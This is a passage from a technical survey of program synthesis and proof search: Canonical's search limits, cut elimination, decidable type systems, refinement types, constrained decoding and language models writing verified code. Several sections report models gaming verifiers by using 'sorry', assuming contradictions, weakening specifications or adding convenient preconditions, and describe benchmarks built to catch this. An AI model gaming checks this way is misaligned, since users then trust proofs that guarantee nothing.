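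If every partial term has 1.6 valid refinements, there are 1.6ᵈ partial terms after d refinements. A solver that produces N partial terms can then reach a depth of about log N / log 1.6. At 2.1 million valid refinements per second, this gives:

| Time | Valid refinements | Depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.1 million | 31 |
| 1 minute | 126 million | 40 |
| 1 hour | 7.6 billion | 48 |
| 1 day | 181 billion | 55 |
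| 1 year | 66 trillion | 68 |

Searching for sixty minutes instead of one allows only about nine more refinements, because 1.6⁹ is about 69. Using a hundred times as many processors would add at most ten. Each refinement adds one symbol to the term, so the estimate for a one-minute search corresponds to a term of about 40 symbols.

Without the constraints, every hole would have 19 candidates, and a minute of search at 23 million attempts per second would reach a depth of only seven.

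The average branching factor is only a rough guide to the size of the search, which also depends on how the choices are distributed. Filling a hole that has one candidate adds depth without increasing the number of partial terms, so long chains of forced moves take little time to search. Suppose six holes in every ten have two candidates and the other four have one. The average is 1.6, and ten refinements multiply the number of partial terms by 2⁶ = 64, so a minute of search reaches a depth of about 45. If one hole in ten has seven candidates and the others have one, the average is still 1.6, but ten refinements multiply the number by only 7, so a minute of search reaches a depth of about 96.

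The measurements also come only from problems that Canonical solved, with premises that people had chosen for it. The unsolved problems may branch more. Canonical also tended to find these proofs early in the last round, which took only 17% of the total time. A complete last round should take about half, because the rounds double in size.

A search can also fail to find a very small term. According to the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, a user asked Canonical in April 2025 for a number x with x · x = 4. Canonical ran out of time, although the answer is 2 with a proof by reflexivity. It works on the later hole first, so it tried to prove ?x · ?x = 4 before it had a value for ?x. The left side does not compute to 4 while ?x is unknown, so the default setting rejected the proof by reflexivity. A version from September 2025 solves the problem.

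In July 2025, Chase Norman wrote in the same discussion that most goals Canonical can't solve within a second fail because the translation from Lean leaves the desired term outside the search space. Searching longer does not solve those goals.

Canonical also repeats some work, because its branches share little except statistics. A modern SAT solver records which choices caused a conflict so that it never repeats that combination, but Canonical has no equivalent. Norman tried a version of this idea and found that it did not work very well. Most branches in type theory are infinite, so the solver never refutes them completely.

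### What it costs to do without lemmas

Canonical uses the lemmas it receives but never introduces its own. This follows from its restriction to terms in normal form. A proof that first establishes A and then uses it has the form

(λ h. q) p

where p proves A, and q is the rest of the proof, which can mention h as often as it likes. Such a term contains a function call that is left to compute, so it is not in normal form. Computing it puts a copy of p in every place where q uses h. Logicians call an intermediate claim of this kind a cut. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that one can eliminate every cut from a proof in first-order logic, so leaving cuts out loses no theorems. It can make proofs much longer, though.

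A short program can have a much longer normal form. Suppose a program sets x₁ = x₀ + x₀, then x₂ = x₁ + x₁, and so on up to x₁₀. It has ten short lines, but its normal form is a single sum with 1,024 copies of x₀.

Lemmas can make proofs much shorter. Suppose a property P holds for 0, and that P(y) always implies P(y + 1). Proving P(1024) directly takes 1,024 steps, but with lemmas it takes ten. The first step uses the given rule twice to prove that P(y) implies P(y + 2), the second uses this lemma twice to prove that P(y) implies P(y + 4), and so on. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) shows that, for a family of statements, the shortest proofs without cuts (the formal counterpart of lemmas) have length more than 2ⁿ, while the length of proofs with cuts grows only linearly in n.

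More complicated lemmas save far more. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, defines a sequence of properties:

```
P₀(x)    is  P(x)
Pₖ₊₁(x)  is  ∀ y, Pₖ(y) → Pₖ(y + 2ˣ)
```

P₁(0) holds because it is just the given rule, and P₁(x) implies P₁(x + 1) because adding 2ˣ twice adds 2ˣ⁺¹. So P₁ obeys the same two laws as P, and by the same argument so do P₂, P₃ and the rest. Setting y = 0 in the definition shows that Pₖ₊₁(x) implies Pₖ(2ˣ). The proof can then start from P₆(0) and go down:

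P₆(0) → P₅(1) → P₄(2) → P₃(4) → P₂(16) → P₁(65,536) → P(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶)

A proof without cuts needs at least 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, because it has to apply the rule "P(y) implies P(y + 1)" to every number below 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. If the proof skipped some number m, P could hold only for the numbers up to m, which would make everything the proof used true but its conclusion false.

Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov discovered this kind of growth, which no tower of exponentials of fixed height can bound, in the 1970s. *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) gives a formula that has a proof of at most 253 steps with cuts but needs at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ clauses in resolution, the method behind many automatic provers.

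These are worst cases in which induction on P is not allowed. In Lean, the recursor for natural numbers proves P(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) at once, so Canonical's ability to find induction predicates makes up for some of the missing lemmas. The predicate can still be hard to find. To prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original, Canonical needed a stronger induction principle for lists, which Norman and Avigad supplied.

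Data from Mathlib suggest that cuts inside a single proof usually matter little but are occasionally indispensable. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, examined about 143,000 Mathlib proofs and found that 74% of the cuts are used only once, so eliminating them copies nothing. But some proofs with hundreds of nested cuts would become 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times larger if the cuts were eliminated. Aryal did not count references to the library's named theorems as cuts, so the figures leave out most of what Mathlib's proofs gain from lemmas. With those theorems available, proofs are short, and the median Mathlib project has 18.5 steps per theorem.

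A solver could try to invent lemmas, but the method that makes Canonical fast would not help. To fill in (λ h. ?q) ?p, the solver would have to choose the proposition that ?p proves, and the goal does not constrain this choice. Norman and Avigad argue that this task needs a separate system that learns which intermediate facts are useful, and language models are an obvious source.

### Premises and definitions

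If the user supplies the lemmas, the solver has to consider each one as a possible head symbol for every hole, so even a useless lemma takes time to reject. A lemma that fits many holes slows the search more because it raises the branching factor. If the factor rose from 1.6 to 2, the depth reached in a minute would fall from 40 to 27, and at 3 it would be 17. Transitivity of equality is a typical example because it fits any hole whose type is an equation a = c and replaces it with holes for proofs of a = ?b and ?b = c, where ?b could be anything.

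Leaving out a premise that the proof needs is worse, since no amount of searching can then find that proof. Canonical avoided this problem in the Natural Number Game because the premises were picked by hand. In a large library, choosing the premises is a separate problem, called premise selection. LeanHammer's *premise-selection* package sends the current goal to a server, which returns the k premises it ranks highest. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) reports that LeanHammer solved 21% more goals in tests with this selector than with existing ones.

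Canonical has supported premise selection since September 2025. In an example from the Zulip Chat Archive, the goal is to prove x = 0 for a natural number x < 1. The selector found the theorem that x / 1 = 0 if x < 1, and Canonical combined it with the rule x / 1 = x.

Automatic tools fail to prove many theorems even when given good premises. In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) ran six tools, not including Canonical, on 196,083 Mathlib theorems. Each tool had 10 seconds per theorem and was given the theorems used in the original proof. Their own tool, Vampire-Hammer, proved 96,289. All six together proved 124,854, or 64%, although some goals were easier than they looked because the tools could also use Lean's background rules.

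The same benchmark shows why Canonical needs a selector. If it tried all 196,083 theorems for every hole, at 23 million attempts per second it would get through only about 117 partial terms per second, compared with 1.2 million in the tests.

Hammers such as Vampire-Hammer translate a goal into a simpler logic, pass it to an external prover and turn the result back into a Lean proof. According to Norman and Avigad, hammers cannot construct functions, so they can help prove properties of an existing program but do not replace a synthesis solver.

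Definitions add symbols too. To compute with a constant, Canonical needs its definition, then the definitions of the constants in that definition, and so on down to primitive notions. The list is short for natural numbers but long for real numbers. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Norman explains that the absolute value of a real number brings in the maximum of two numbers, then the theory of lattices (ordered structures in which any two elements have a maximum and a minimum), and then the types of everything these mention. Canonical can leave some of these symbols out of the search and use them only for computation, but it still has to process their definitions.

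Patrick Massot ran into this problem in May 2025 with the standard exercise of proving that if a function is continuous at a point and a sequence tends to that point, then the function's values along the sequence tend to its value there. The proof is short and needs only logic and two definitions. Canonical could not prove any part of it, not even a last step that two of Lean's simple tactics prove immediately. By September, Norman had changed how Canonical represents structures, and it could then prove the whole statement.

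### Programs within reach

The append function from Canonical's example has 12 symbols after its input variables, not counting the arguments that Lean fills in. The certified maximum of two numbers has about 25, counted the same way. Canonical would also have to find the omitted arguments, but the types determine most of them. A minute of search could plausibly find programs of this size.

Insertion sort is a slightly larger program:

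```
def ins (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: ins x ys

def isort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => ins x (isort xs)
```

The expressions to the right of the arrows `=>` contain only about 20 symbols, but the proof is harder to find. The specification requires the output to be in order and to have the same elements as the input. The usual proof shows by induction that `ins` has both properties, which requires two case splits on x ≤ y, and then does two more inductions for `isort`. A solver given only the specification also has no name for `ins`, so a normal-form term would repeat its whole definition wherever the proof mentions it. Canonical often failed on Natural Number Game problems that needed several inductions, so it probably can't find a certified sorting function unless the user supplies `ins` and the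 lemmas about it.

A term can also be much longer than its source code. In June 2025, a user of the Zulip Chat Archive asked whether Canonical could prove a theorem about looking up values in a tree. Norman's proof has three short cases, but the term that Lean generates from it is very long because it also has to rule out impossible combinations of inputs and show that the recursion ends. Canonical had trouble with the impossible combinations, but it filled in each of the three cases once Norman had split the problem by hand.

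No later test of Canonical on program synthesis appears to have been published. Norman and Avigad's 2026 benchmark, DTTBench, consists of theorems. The 2025 scores predate several improvements to Canonical. Since June 2025, for example, it has been able to use Lean's simplification rules as if they were computation rules, which shortens many proofs.

Tests of rival solvers do not supply the missing evidence. *NSynC* (2026) describes a solver that builds programs from a type and a set of input-output examples, without using dependent types as specifications. Its preliminary tests use randomly generated problems with 20 examples each and a 60-second limit. The target programs have a size of at most 10 by the paper's own measure and at most five levels of pattern matching.

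*Synthesis Benchmarks for Automated Reasoning* (Hajdu, Hozzová and colleagues, 2025) reports that there was no standard set of problems for synthesis from specifications of the form "for every input there is an output such that...", and provides one. Its specifications can forbid certain symbols in the program, so that a solver asked to compute f(x) cannot just return f(x). Testing Canonical on these problems would show which programs it can certify much better than the Natural Number Game does.

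## Restricted languages in which the search always ends

A solver for dependent types may run forever on an empty type. In some weaker languages inhabitation is decidable, so a solver can stop and report that no program of the requested type exists. Types in these languages express less about what a program must do, and the answer can still take impractically long.

### Simple types

Simple types consist of base types, such as P and Q, and the function types built from them. A solver needs only two rules. If the goal is A → B, it adds A to the hypotheses (the types in scope) and looks for a term of type B. If the goal is a base type P, it picks a hypothesis that ends in P, such as A → B → P, and looks for terms of types A and B.

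For the type (P → P) → P, the first rule gives the hypothesis f : P → P and the goal P. Only f has a type ending in P, and applying it produces the goal P again with the same hypotheses. A shortest term never contains such a repeat, so the solver can abandon the branch. There is no other branch, so the type is empty.

The solver has to compare the hypotheses as well as the goals. Dowek and Jiang (2023), in *Eigenvariables, bracketing and the decidability of positive minimal predicate logic*, give an example in which the same goal comes up twice on the way to a solution:

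```
type:  ((((P → Q) → P) → P) → Q) → Q
term:  λ a. a (λ b. b (λ c. a (λ d. c)))
```

The search begins with the goal Q and the hypothesis a. After using a and b, it reaches the goal Q again, but by then it also has the hypothesis c : P, without which it cannot finish. A solver that stopped at the second Q would wrongly report that the type is empty.

*Inhabitation in Simply-Typed Lambda-Calculus through a Lambda-Calculus for Proof Search* (Espírito Santo, Matthes and Pinto, 2018) describes a search that closes a branch only when a base goal recurs with the same set of hypothesis types. Every type in the search is a part of the original type, so there are finitely many such combinations and every branch ends. The method also decides whether a type has finitely many inhabitants in normal form, and counts them if it does. For example, P → P → P has two, while (P → P) → P → P has infinitely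 many because a term can apply its first input any number of times.

The same argument limits the memory the search needs. In a type with n symbols, a branch can gain a new hypothesis type at most n times, and between two gains it can visit at most n different base goals. So no branch is longer than about n² steps, and the solver has to store only the current branch. The number of branches can still be exponential. In 1979 Richard Statman proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

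Simple types are very weak specifications. The maximum, the minimum and the function that always returns 0 all have the type Nat → Nat → Nat. In a language with constants such as 0, a data type is never empty, so the solver's ability to detect empty types has little use there.

### Types with "for all"

Polymorphic types can begin with "for all types X", which makes them more informative. Nat → Nat has infinitely many inhabitants, but ∀X. X → X has only the identity function, because a program that must work for every X can only return its input. The standard language with polymorphic types is System F. Martin Löb proved in 1976 that its inhabitation problem is undecidable, and Andrej Dudenhefner and Jakob Rehof later found a simpler proof.

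*What's Decidable about (Atomic) Polymorphism?* (Pistone and Tranchini, 2021) outlines an argument that translates statements about objects and their relations into types. Each object becomes a type variable, a relation between two objects becomes a type built from their two variables, and "for all objects" becomes "for all types". The translated type has an inhabitant exactly when the original statement has a proof, and no algorithm can decide which of these statements have proofs.

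The translation also works in atomic System F, where only another type variable may replace X. This language is so weak that each of its programs has a simple type, and Pistone and Tranchini prove that type checking is decidable in it. A solver can therefore check any proposed program but cannot always determine whether a program of a given type exists. Inhabitation is decidable in ML, which is the basis of languages such as OCaml and allows "for all" only at the front of a type.

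In practice, the solver has to choose a type for a type variable. *Constraint-Based Type-Directed Program Synthesis* (Osera, 2019) gives the example of `map`, which applies a function from `a` to `b` to every element of a list. If the goal is a list of Booleans, `b` must be Boolean, but `a` could be any type. Earlier synthesisers tried one type after another. Osera's tool leaves `a` open until other parts of the program determine it, much as Canonical does with its metavariables.

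Positive types avoid this choice. In a positive type, "for all" may appear in the result or in an input of an input, but not in an input itself. The solver then meets "for all" only as a goal, where it introduces a fresh variable and continues. Even so, a simple loop check can fail, as Dowek and Jiang show with

((∀x. P(x) → Q) → Q) → Q

To prove Q, the solver has to use the hypothesis, which requires a proof of P(x) → Q for a fresh x. The solver adds P(x) to the hypotheses and returns to the goal Q. Later rounds add P(x′), P(x″) and so on, so the set of hypotheses never repeats. Dowek and Jiang's algorithm marks the old x as out of scope and merges duplicate entries, so P(x) and P(x′) both become "P holds for some earlier object". The hypotheses then repeat, and the search stops with the answer "no".

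The method also decides inhabitation for the positive types of System F. These include the usual encodings of Booleans and natural numbers, such as ∀X. X → X → X for Booleans. But the type of a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has a "for all" in its input, so it is not positive. The same restriction excludes most programs that process data.

### Intersection types and component libraries

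An intersection type A ∩ B contains the terms that have both types. If Even and Odd are types of numbers, the function that adds 1 has the type (Even → Odd) ∩ (Odd → Even), which constrains its behaviour more than Nat → Nat does. To inhabit an intersection type, the solver has to find one term that meets several goals.

The difficulty of deciding whether an intersection type is inhabited depends on the type's rank, which measures how deeply intersections are nested in the inputs of functions. Paweł Urzyczyn showed in 2009 that inhabitation is decidable at rank 2, though it can require exponential memory, and undecidable from rank 3 upwards. *Rank 3 Inhabitation of Intersection Types Revisited* (Dudenhefner and Rehof, 2017) proves the undecidability result by making the search simulate a Turing machine.

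Each cell of the machine's tape has its own goal. The goal's type records the symbol in the cell and, at the position of the machine's head, also the machine's state. The same term must solve all the goals. Each piece of that term performs one step of the machine by changing only the goals for the current cell and one neighbour. Before the run starts, the solver can add any number of cells. The type has an inhabitant exactly when the machine accepts, and the inhabitant lists the machine's steps in order.

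Another restriction is to forbid new functions. In combinatory logic, a solver may only apply the functions in a given library to each other. Inhabitation is still undecidable for arbitrary libraries with type variables. In 2012 Boris Düdder, Moritz Martens, Rehof and Urzyczyn studied bounded combinatory logic, in which the types that replace a type variable may have a depth of at most k. Only finitely many replacements exist, so the solver can list every use of every library function and search among finitely many goals.

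With intersection types, the problem is complete for (k + 2)-fold exponential time. Even for k = 0, the worst-case running time can grow like 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a polynomial in the input size. With simple types, exponential time is enough for every fixed k.

The solver builds programs by combining existing components. For example, it could connect a sensor function of type Real ∩ Celsius to a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter to produce a Fahrenheit reading. It does not check that the components' type labels are correct, so a converter with the wrong formula would still fit. If the solver answers "no", these components cannot be combined to give the requested type within the depth limit.

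| Language | Inhabitation | What its types can state |
|---|---|---|
| Simple types | decidable, PSPACE-complete | the kinds of data that go in and out |
| ML | decidable | also that a function works for all types |
| System F, full or atomic | undecidable | "for all types" in any position |
| Positive types of System F | decidable | "for all types", except in inputs |
| Intersection types of rank 2 | decidable, exponential memory | several types for one program |
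| Intersection types of rank 3 or more | undecidable | the same, with deeper nesting |
| k-bounded combinatory logic with intersections | decidable, (k + 2)-fold exponential time | how given components fit together |

### Refinement types

None of these languages can express that one number is at least as large as another. Refinement types can, because they attach a condition to an ordinary type. For example, {v : Int | v ≥ 0} is the type of non-negative integers. Liquid types, which Patrick Rondon, Ming Kawaguchi and Ranjit Jhala introduced in 2008, restrict these conditions to a decidable logic, typically linear arithmetic without quantifiers, which has addition and comparison but no products of two variables. An SMT solver, which determines whether a logical formula over numbers or other data has a solution, can then check the conditions.

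Synquid, a synthesiser that Nadia Polikarpova, Ivan Kuraj and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2016, searches for programs of such types. The maximum of two integers has the specification

```
x : Int → y : Int →
  {v : Int | x ≤ v ∧ y ≤ v ∧ (v = x ∨ v = y)}
```

Suppose the synthesiser first tries the program that returns x. With x in place of v, the condition reduces to y ≤ x, which fails for x = 1 and y = 2. Synquid does not have to discard the candidate. It looks for a test under which the candidate would be correct, finds y ≤ x, and uses it as the condition of an if-expression. For the other branch it can assume that y ≤ x is false, and it tries y. The SMT solver then has to find integers that satisfy

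```
¬(y ≤ x) ∧ ¬(x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ y ∧ (y = x ∨ y = y))
```

The first part requires y > x. In the second, everything except x ≤ y is trivially true, so it requires x > y. The solver reports that no integers satisfy both, so the branch has no counterexample. The finished program is `if y ≤ x then x else y`, and it required no hand-written proof.

For a small expression like this one, the SMT solver gives a definite answer about each candidate. When a program calls another function, the checker uses only that function's type, so it may reject a correct program. There are also infinitely many candidates, so Synquid searches up to a depth limit, and a failure means only that it found no program within that limit.

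The user also has to trust more software with Synquid than with Lean. Synquid relies on an SMT solver, a large program whose result here comes without a term that a small kernel could check. Synquid therefore verifies its programs without certifying them in the strict sense.

Many specifications cannot be expressed in the decidable logic. For example, the condition that r is the integer square root of n, r · r ≤ n < (r + 1) · (r + 1), multiplies variables. Yuri Matiyasevich's 1970 theorem about polynomial equations shows that allowing such products for integers would make the logic undecidable. Associativity, f (f x y) z = f x (f y z) for all x, y and z, is also excluded, because it relates several calls of the same function and a refinement on the result describes one call at a time.

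Some properties need a workaround. "Every element of the list is at most as large as the next" contains a quantifier, but a programmer can build it into the list type by requiring each tail to contain only elements at least as large as the element before that tail. Requiring the output to have the same elements as the input is harder if the logic has sets but no way to count repetitions. A faulty sorting function could turn [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2], which is in order and has the same length and set of elements.

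### Checking every case

If the inputs come from a finite type, a computer can decide a specification by evaluating every case. Lean's `decide` tactic works this way:

```
example : ∀ a b : Bool, (a && b) = (b && a) := by decide
```

The kernel evaluates all four cases itself, so the result is a certified proof. If the statement is false, the evaluation shows that too.

Finite checks can find errors that a proof about natural numbers does not rule out. The program a + (b − a) computes the maximum on Lean's natural numbers, but on 8-bit machine words subtraction wraps around, and the program always returns b. Checking all 65,536 pairs exposes the error, for example at a = 1 and b = 0. However, a program that passes all 65,536 checks may still fail on larger numbers.

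The time needed to check every case rises quickly with the size of the input. A pair of 32-bit words has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. Lean's `native_decide` is faster than `decide` because it runs compiled code, but it adds an axiom that makes the proof depend on the compiler. The `bv_decide` tactic translates statements about machine words into Boolean formulas for a SAT solver, which can often rule out huge numbers of cases together but still takes exponential time in the worst case.

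Synthesis can take little computation if the specification relates each output only to its own input. For the maximum of two 8-bit words, a solver can try the 256 possible outputs for each pair of inputs, which takes at most 16.8 million checks. If some pair has no acceptable output, no program meets the specification. Otherwise the result is a lookup table with 65,536 entries, which is correct but not the kind of program a programmer usually wants. A requirement such as associativity makes the entries depend on each other, so the solver has to choose among whole tables, of which there are 256⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

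### Type-constrained decoding

Inhabitation search over simple types can also constrain a language model as it writes a program. The model produces one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each token before accepting it. If no well-typed program can begin with the text so far plus the new token, the system sets the token's probability to zero and samples another.

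In one TypeScript example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects a string. CodeLlama 34B on its own continued with `, 10)`, which does not compile. The constraint system searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From `number`, the member `toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`. The system therefore allows `.toString()` and blocks the comma.

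This graph can be infinite, since some operations produce ever more complicated function types. The search skips most of these so that it always ends. The search is sound, because every partial program it accepts has a well-typed completion, but incomplete, because it sometimes blocks a program that could have been completed.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. On average, 94% of the compilation errors were type errors. When the models wrote functions from a description, the type constraints removed 74.8% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP, while a perfect syntax checker would have removed at most 9.0% and 4.8%. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the model got stuck in a loop after a correction and never finished the program. The constraints increased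 median generation time by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms. This figure depends on the set-up, in which Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint system and used the system to regenerate only the others. They did this because the system supports only part of TypeScript.

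Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the constraints to every program and found the opposite. The same six models passed more tests without constraints in almost every configuration. At the lowest temperature setting, where sampling is least random, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them.

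The main cause was incompleteness. The constraint system rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints. One of them called a function `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the system does not support. Under the constraints, the model had already written `is` and could not finish that name, so it completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in test for values that are not numbers. The program compiled but no longer counted palindromes.

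Biagiola and colleagues also tested a complete constraint system for the syntax of TOML, a format for configuration files. Constrained generation did better than unconstrained generation in this test, by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. *Language Models Need Some Space* (2026) likewise attributes the harm to a mismatch between the language a model has learned and the one the constraints allow.

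A complete type checker would still accept wrong programs. One HumanEval task is to find the largest divisor of a number. The required type specifies only that the function takes a number and returns a number, so a function that always returns 1 has that type. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) points out that type constraints can exclude ill-typed programs but do not make the model better at choosing among the well-typed ones.

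Later systems enforce other properties during generation. *ChopChop* (Nagy, 2026) presents a framework that can require the output to be equivalent to a reference program. This constrains what the program computes, but someone must already have a correct program. *AGDecode* (2026) applies rules about context and meaning to unfinished output.

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of the guarantee for Rust, a language with strict rules about memory use. Its tool closes the open brackets of an unfinished program, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the result. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message and can revise what it has written. The tool doesn't need access to the model's token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models.

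Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved in Lean, for a small language modelled on Rust, that the method never rejects a program that could still be completed. It may accept one that cannot be completed, but only if the program stops in the middle of a statement. For full Rust, they argue informally, feature by feature, that the method still never rejects a completable program. In tests with seven models, the method reduced compilation errors and, in most configurations, produced more correct programs than waiting to check the finished file. A rejection means only that the program cannot be made to compile.

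## Language models that write both program and proof

A program that compiles can still compute the wrong thing, so a model that revises its drafts using only a compiler's error messages may not produce a correct program. If a proof checker supplies the error messages instead, the same process can produce a program that meets a full specification. This is now the common way to produce verified programs with AI, and it doesn't require a complete solver.

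### Proposing and checking

A language model receives a specification and writes a program, a proof, and any lemmas the proof uses. A checker then processes the whole file. If it finds an error, the model receives the error message and revises its draft. This continues until the checker accepts the file or the budget runs out.

Suppose a model's first draft for the maximum of two numbers is

```
def mx (a b : Nat) : Nat := a + (b - a)

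theorem mx_spec (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ mx a b ∧ b ≤ mx a b ∧ (mx a b = a ∨ mx a b = b) := by
  omega
```

Here `omega` is a Lean tactic for linear arithmetic. It does not expand definitions, so it treats `mx a b` as an unknown number and fails, although the program is correct. The error message lists constraints that a possible counterexample would satisfy, with `mx a b` as a separate unknown. This strongly suggests that the proof must first replace `mx a b` with its definition. If the model inserts the line `unfold mx` before `omega`, Lean accepts the file.

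*RAIN* (2026), which presents an agent specialised in Rocq proofs, argues that connecting a general-purpose coding agent to the checker is not enough for large projects.

An accepted file carries the same guarantee as a term from a complete solver, because the kernel checks only the term and its type. It also carries the same risks, including bugs in the kernel, compiler or runtime. But a model writes source code instead of just filling in a term, so it has more ways to avoid the task. It could weaken the specification, declare a convenient axiom, or leave a `sorry` in the proof. The user therefore has to prevent the model from changing the specification and check which axioms the result depends on.

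The loop is incomplete because a model may repeat the same mistake until the budget runs out, even if a short proof exists. Running a complete solver in the background would restore completeness in theory, but an exhaustive search reaches a length of only about 40 symbols in a minute.

Undecidability limits the loop as it does any other algorithm. If the loop stops without producing a verified program, the user still doesn't know whether one exists, just as when a solver times out.

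The model's main advantage over Canonical is that it can invent lemmas. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### Competition problems in Rust

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. The models had to write Rust programs for Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against a specification. Verus relies on an SMT solver, so it verifies programs but does not certify them in the strict sense.

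One of the problems is to find the first and last position of a target number in a sorted list. The usual program runs two binary searches. In the first, the variables `lo` and `hi` mark the part of the list that is still in question, and each step halves that part. The code is short, but Verus cannot work out by itself why the loop is correct. The model has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass:

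- every number before position `lo` is smaller than the target;
- every number from position `hi` onwards is at least as large as the target.

The model must also state that `hi - lo` shrinks on every pass, to show that the loop ends. When `lo` and `hi` meet, the two statements imply that this position holds the first number that is not smaller than the target. Verus can check each step, but someone has to supply the invariant.

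In May 2026, the strongest model was GPT-5.5:

| Task | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 981 | 97.51% |
| Specification | 575 | 57.16% |
| Proof | 139 | 13.82% |
| All three together | 68 | 6.76% |

Multiplying the three separate rates gives 7.7%, which is close to the combined score, as would be expected if failures at each stage were unrelated. The proof stage has by far the lowest success rate. The longest reference proof has 1,769 lines, compared with 334 for the longest reference program.

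Every problem in the benchmark has a proof. Xie and colleagues wrote the first 91 by hand and built the rest with a coding agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex. The agent repaired its proofs repeatedly and could consult lemmas, templates and examples from the first 91. If it had not succeeded after 20 minutes, an expert gave it feedback or finished the proof, and the team discarded any problem still unproved after another 20 minutes. An older model with good tools and some human help therefore solved many problems that GPT-5.5 failed in the test. The low scores reflect a model's ability to write such proofs under test conditions more than the difficulty of obtaining them at all.

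The specifications also needed checking. An early specification for the two-position problem did not require each position to be either −1, meaning "not found", or non-negative, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8]. Xie and colleagues found 60 such gaps by converting specifications into executable tests and running them on wrong answers.

### The same algorithms in three languages

The choice of proof language also affects the score. Zhao and colleagues gave models equivalent specifications of the same 77 textbook algorithms in Verus, Lean and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in SMT-based verifier. The models could revise their answers after each error message. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage that the verifier accepted, and the second is the percentage left after another language model removed answers that did not implement the requested algorithm.

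| Model and budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4 → 42.9 | 14.3 → 11.7 | 23.4 → 11.7 |
| Gemini-3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8 → 40.3 | 26.0 → 24.7 | 9.1 → 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 15 rounds | 21.0 → 13.5 | 7.7 → 7.0 | 12.6 → 7.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44.2 → 28.6 | 13.0 → 10.4 | 26.0 → 14.3 |

The filter removed two kinds of answer. The first kind contained no real proof, because the model had used `sorry` or had told the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. In Lean, `sorry` causes a warning, not an error, so a test that only checks whether the file compiles accepts it. Checking Lean's axiom list would have caught these answers without a second model.

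Other answers were properly verified but used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. For example, a model might implement union-find, a data structure for tracking which items belong to the same group, without the shortcut that makes it fast. The program can still meet the specification if the specification does not mention speed.

Zhao and colleagues also compared using computing time to repair one answer repeatedly with using it to start several answers from scratch. Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over 15 rounds of repair. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, stopped improving after a few rounds, and it did at least as well with fresh attempts for the same amount of computation. With ten runs, it solved 11 of the 77 problems in Lean, more than either of the proprietary models in the table solved in a single run.

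The errors differed by language. In Dafny, models usually wrote valid code and spent their repair rounds on the logic. In Verus, they often wrote code that the tool could not parse. In Lean, they had trouble finding the right proof steps and sometimes used tactics or lemmas that do not exist.

Algorithms whose correctness depends on the whole data structure were the hardest. In a red-black tree, a type of balanced search tree, it is fairly easy to prove that one local rearrangement keeps the elements in order, but proving insertion correct also requires showing that every path from the root still has the same number of black nodes. Reported success rates on an earlier benchmark with many simple tasks were above 80% in Dafny and 40% in Verus, which Zhao and colleagues consider inflated.

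### Models that write their own specification

Most users have no formal specification and can only describe what they want in English. If the model also writes the specification, it can make its own proof easier. For a function that should return the maximum of two numbers a and b, the model could leave out a requirement, so that a + b passes, or add the precondition that a and b are equal, so that returning a is always correct.

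*SELF-SPEC VERIFIABLE CODE GENERATION* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that detects both tricks. It has 100 problems each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, experts listed the properties that the specification should contain, and the model is not given this list. The model writes a specification and then a program, and the usual verifier for that language checks the program against the specification. A separate procedure compares the specification with the experts' list.

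The model's specification must imply every output requirement on the list, so leaving one out counts as a failure. The listed precondition must imply the model's precondition, so excluding a permitted input also counts as a failure. An SMT solver and fixed matching rules decide each case, without a language model as judge. A problem counts as solved only if the specification covers the whole list and the program verifies.

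In September 2026, Qian and colleagues reported that the models' own specifications were still a major bottleneck, and that more sophisticated specifications did not necessarily lead to more verified programs. The second result makes sense because each additional requirement must also be proved. Testing the specification and the program separately hides this trade-off, because the program is then usually checked against an expert's specification.

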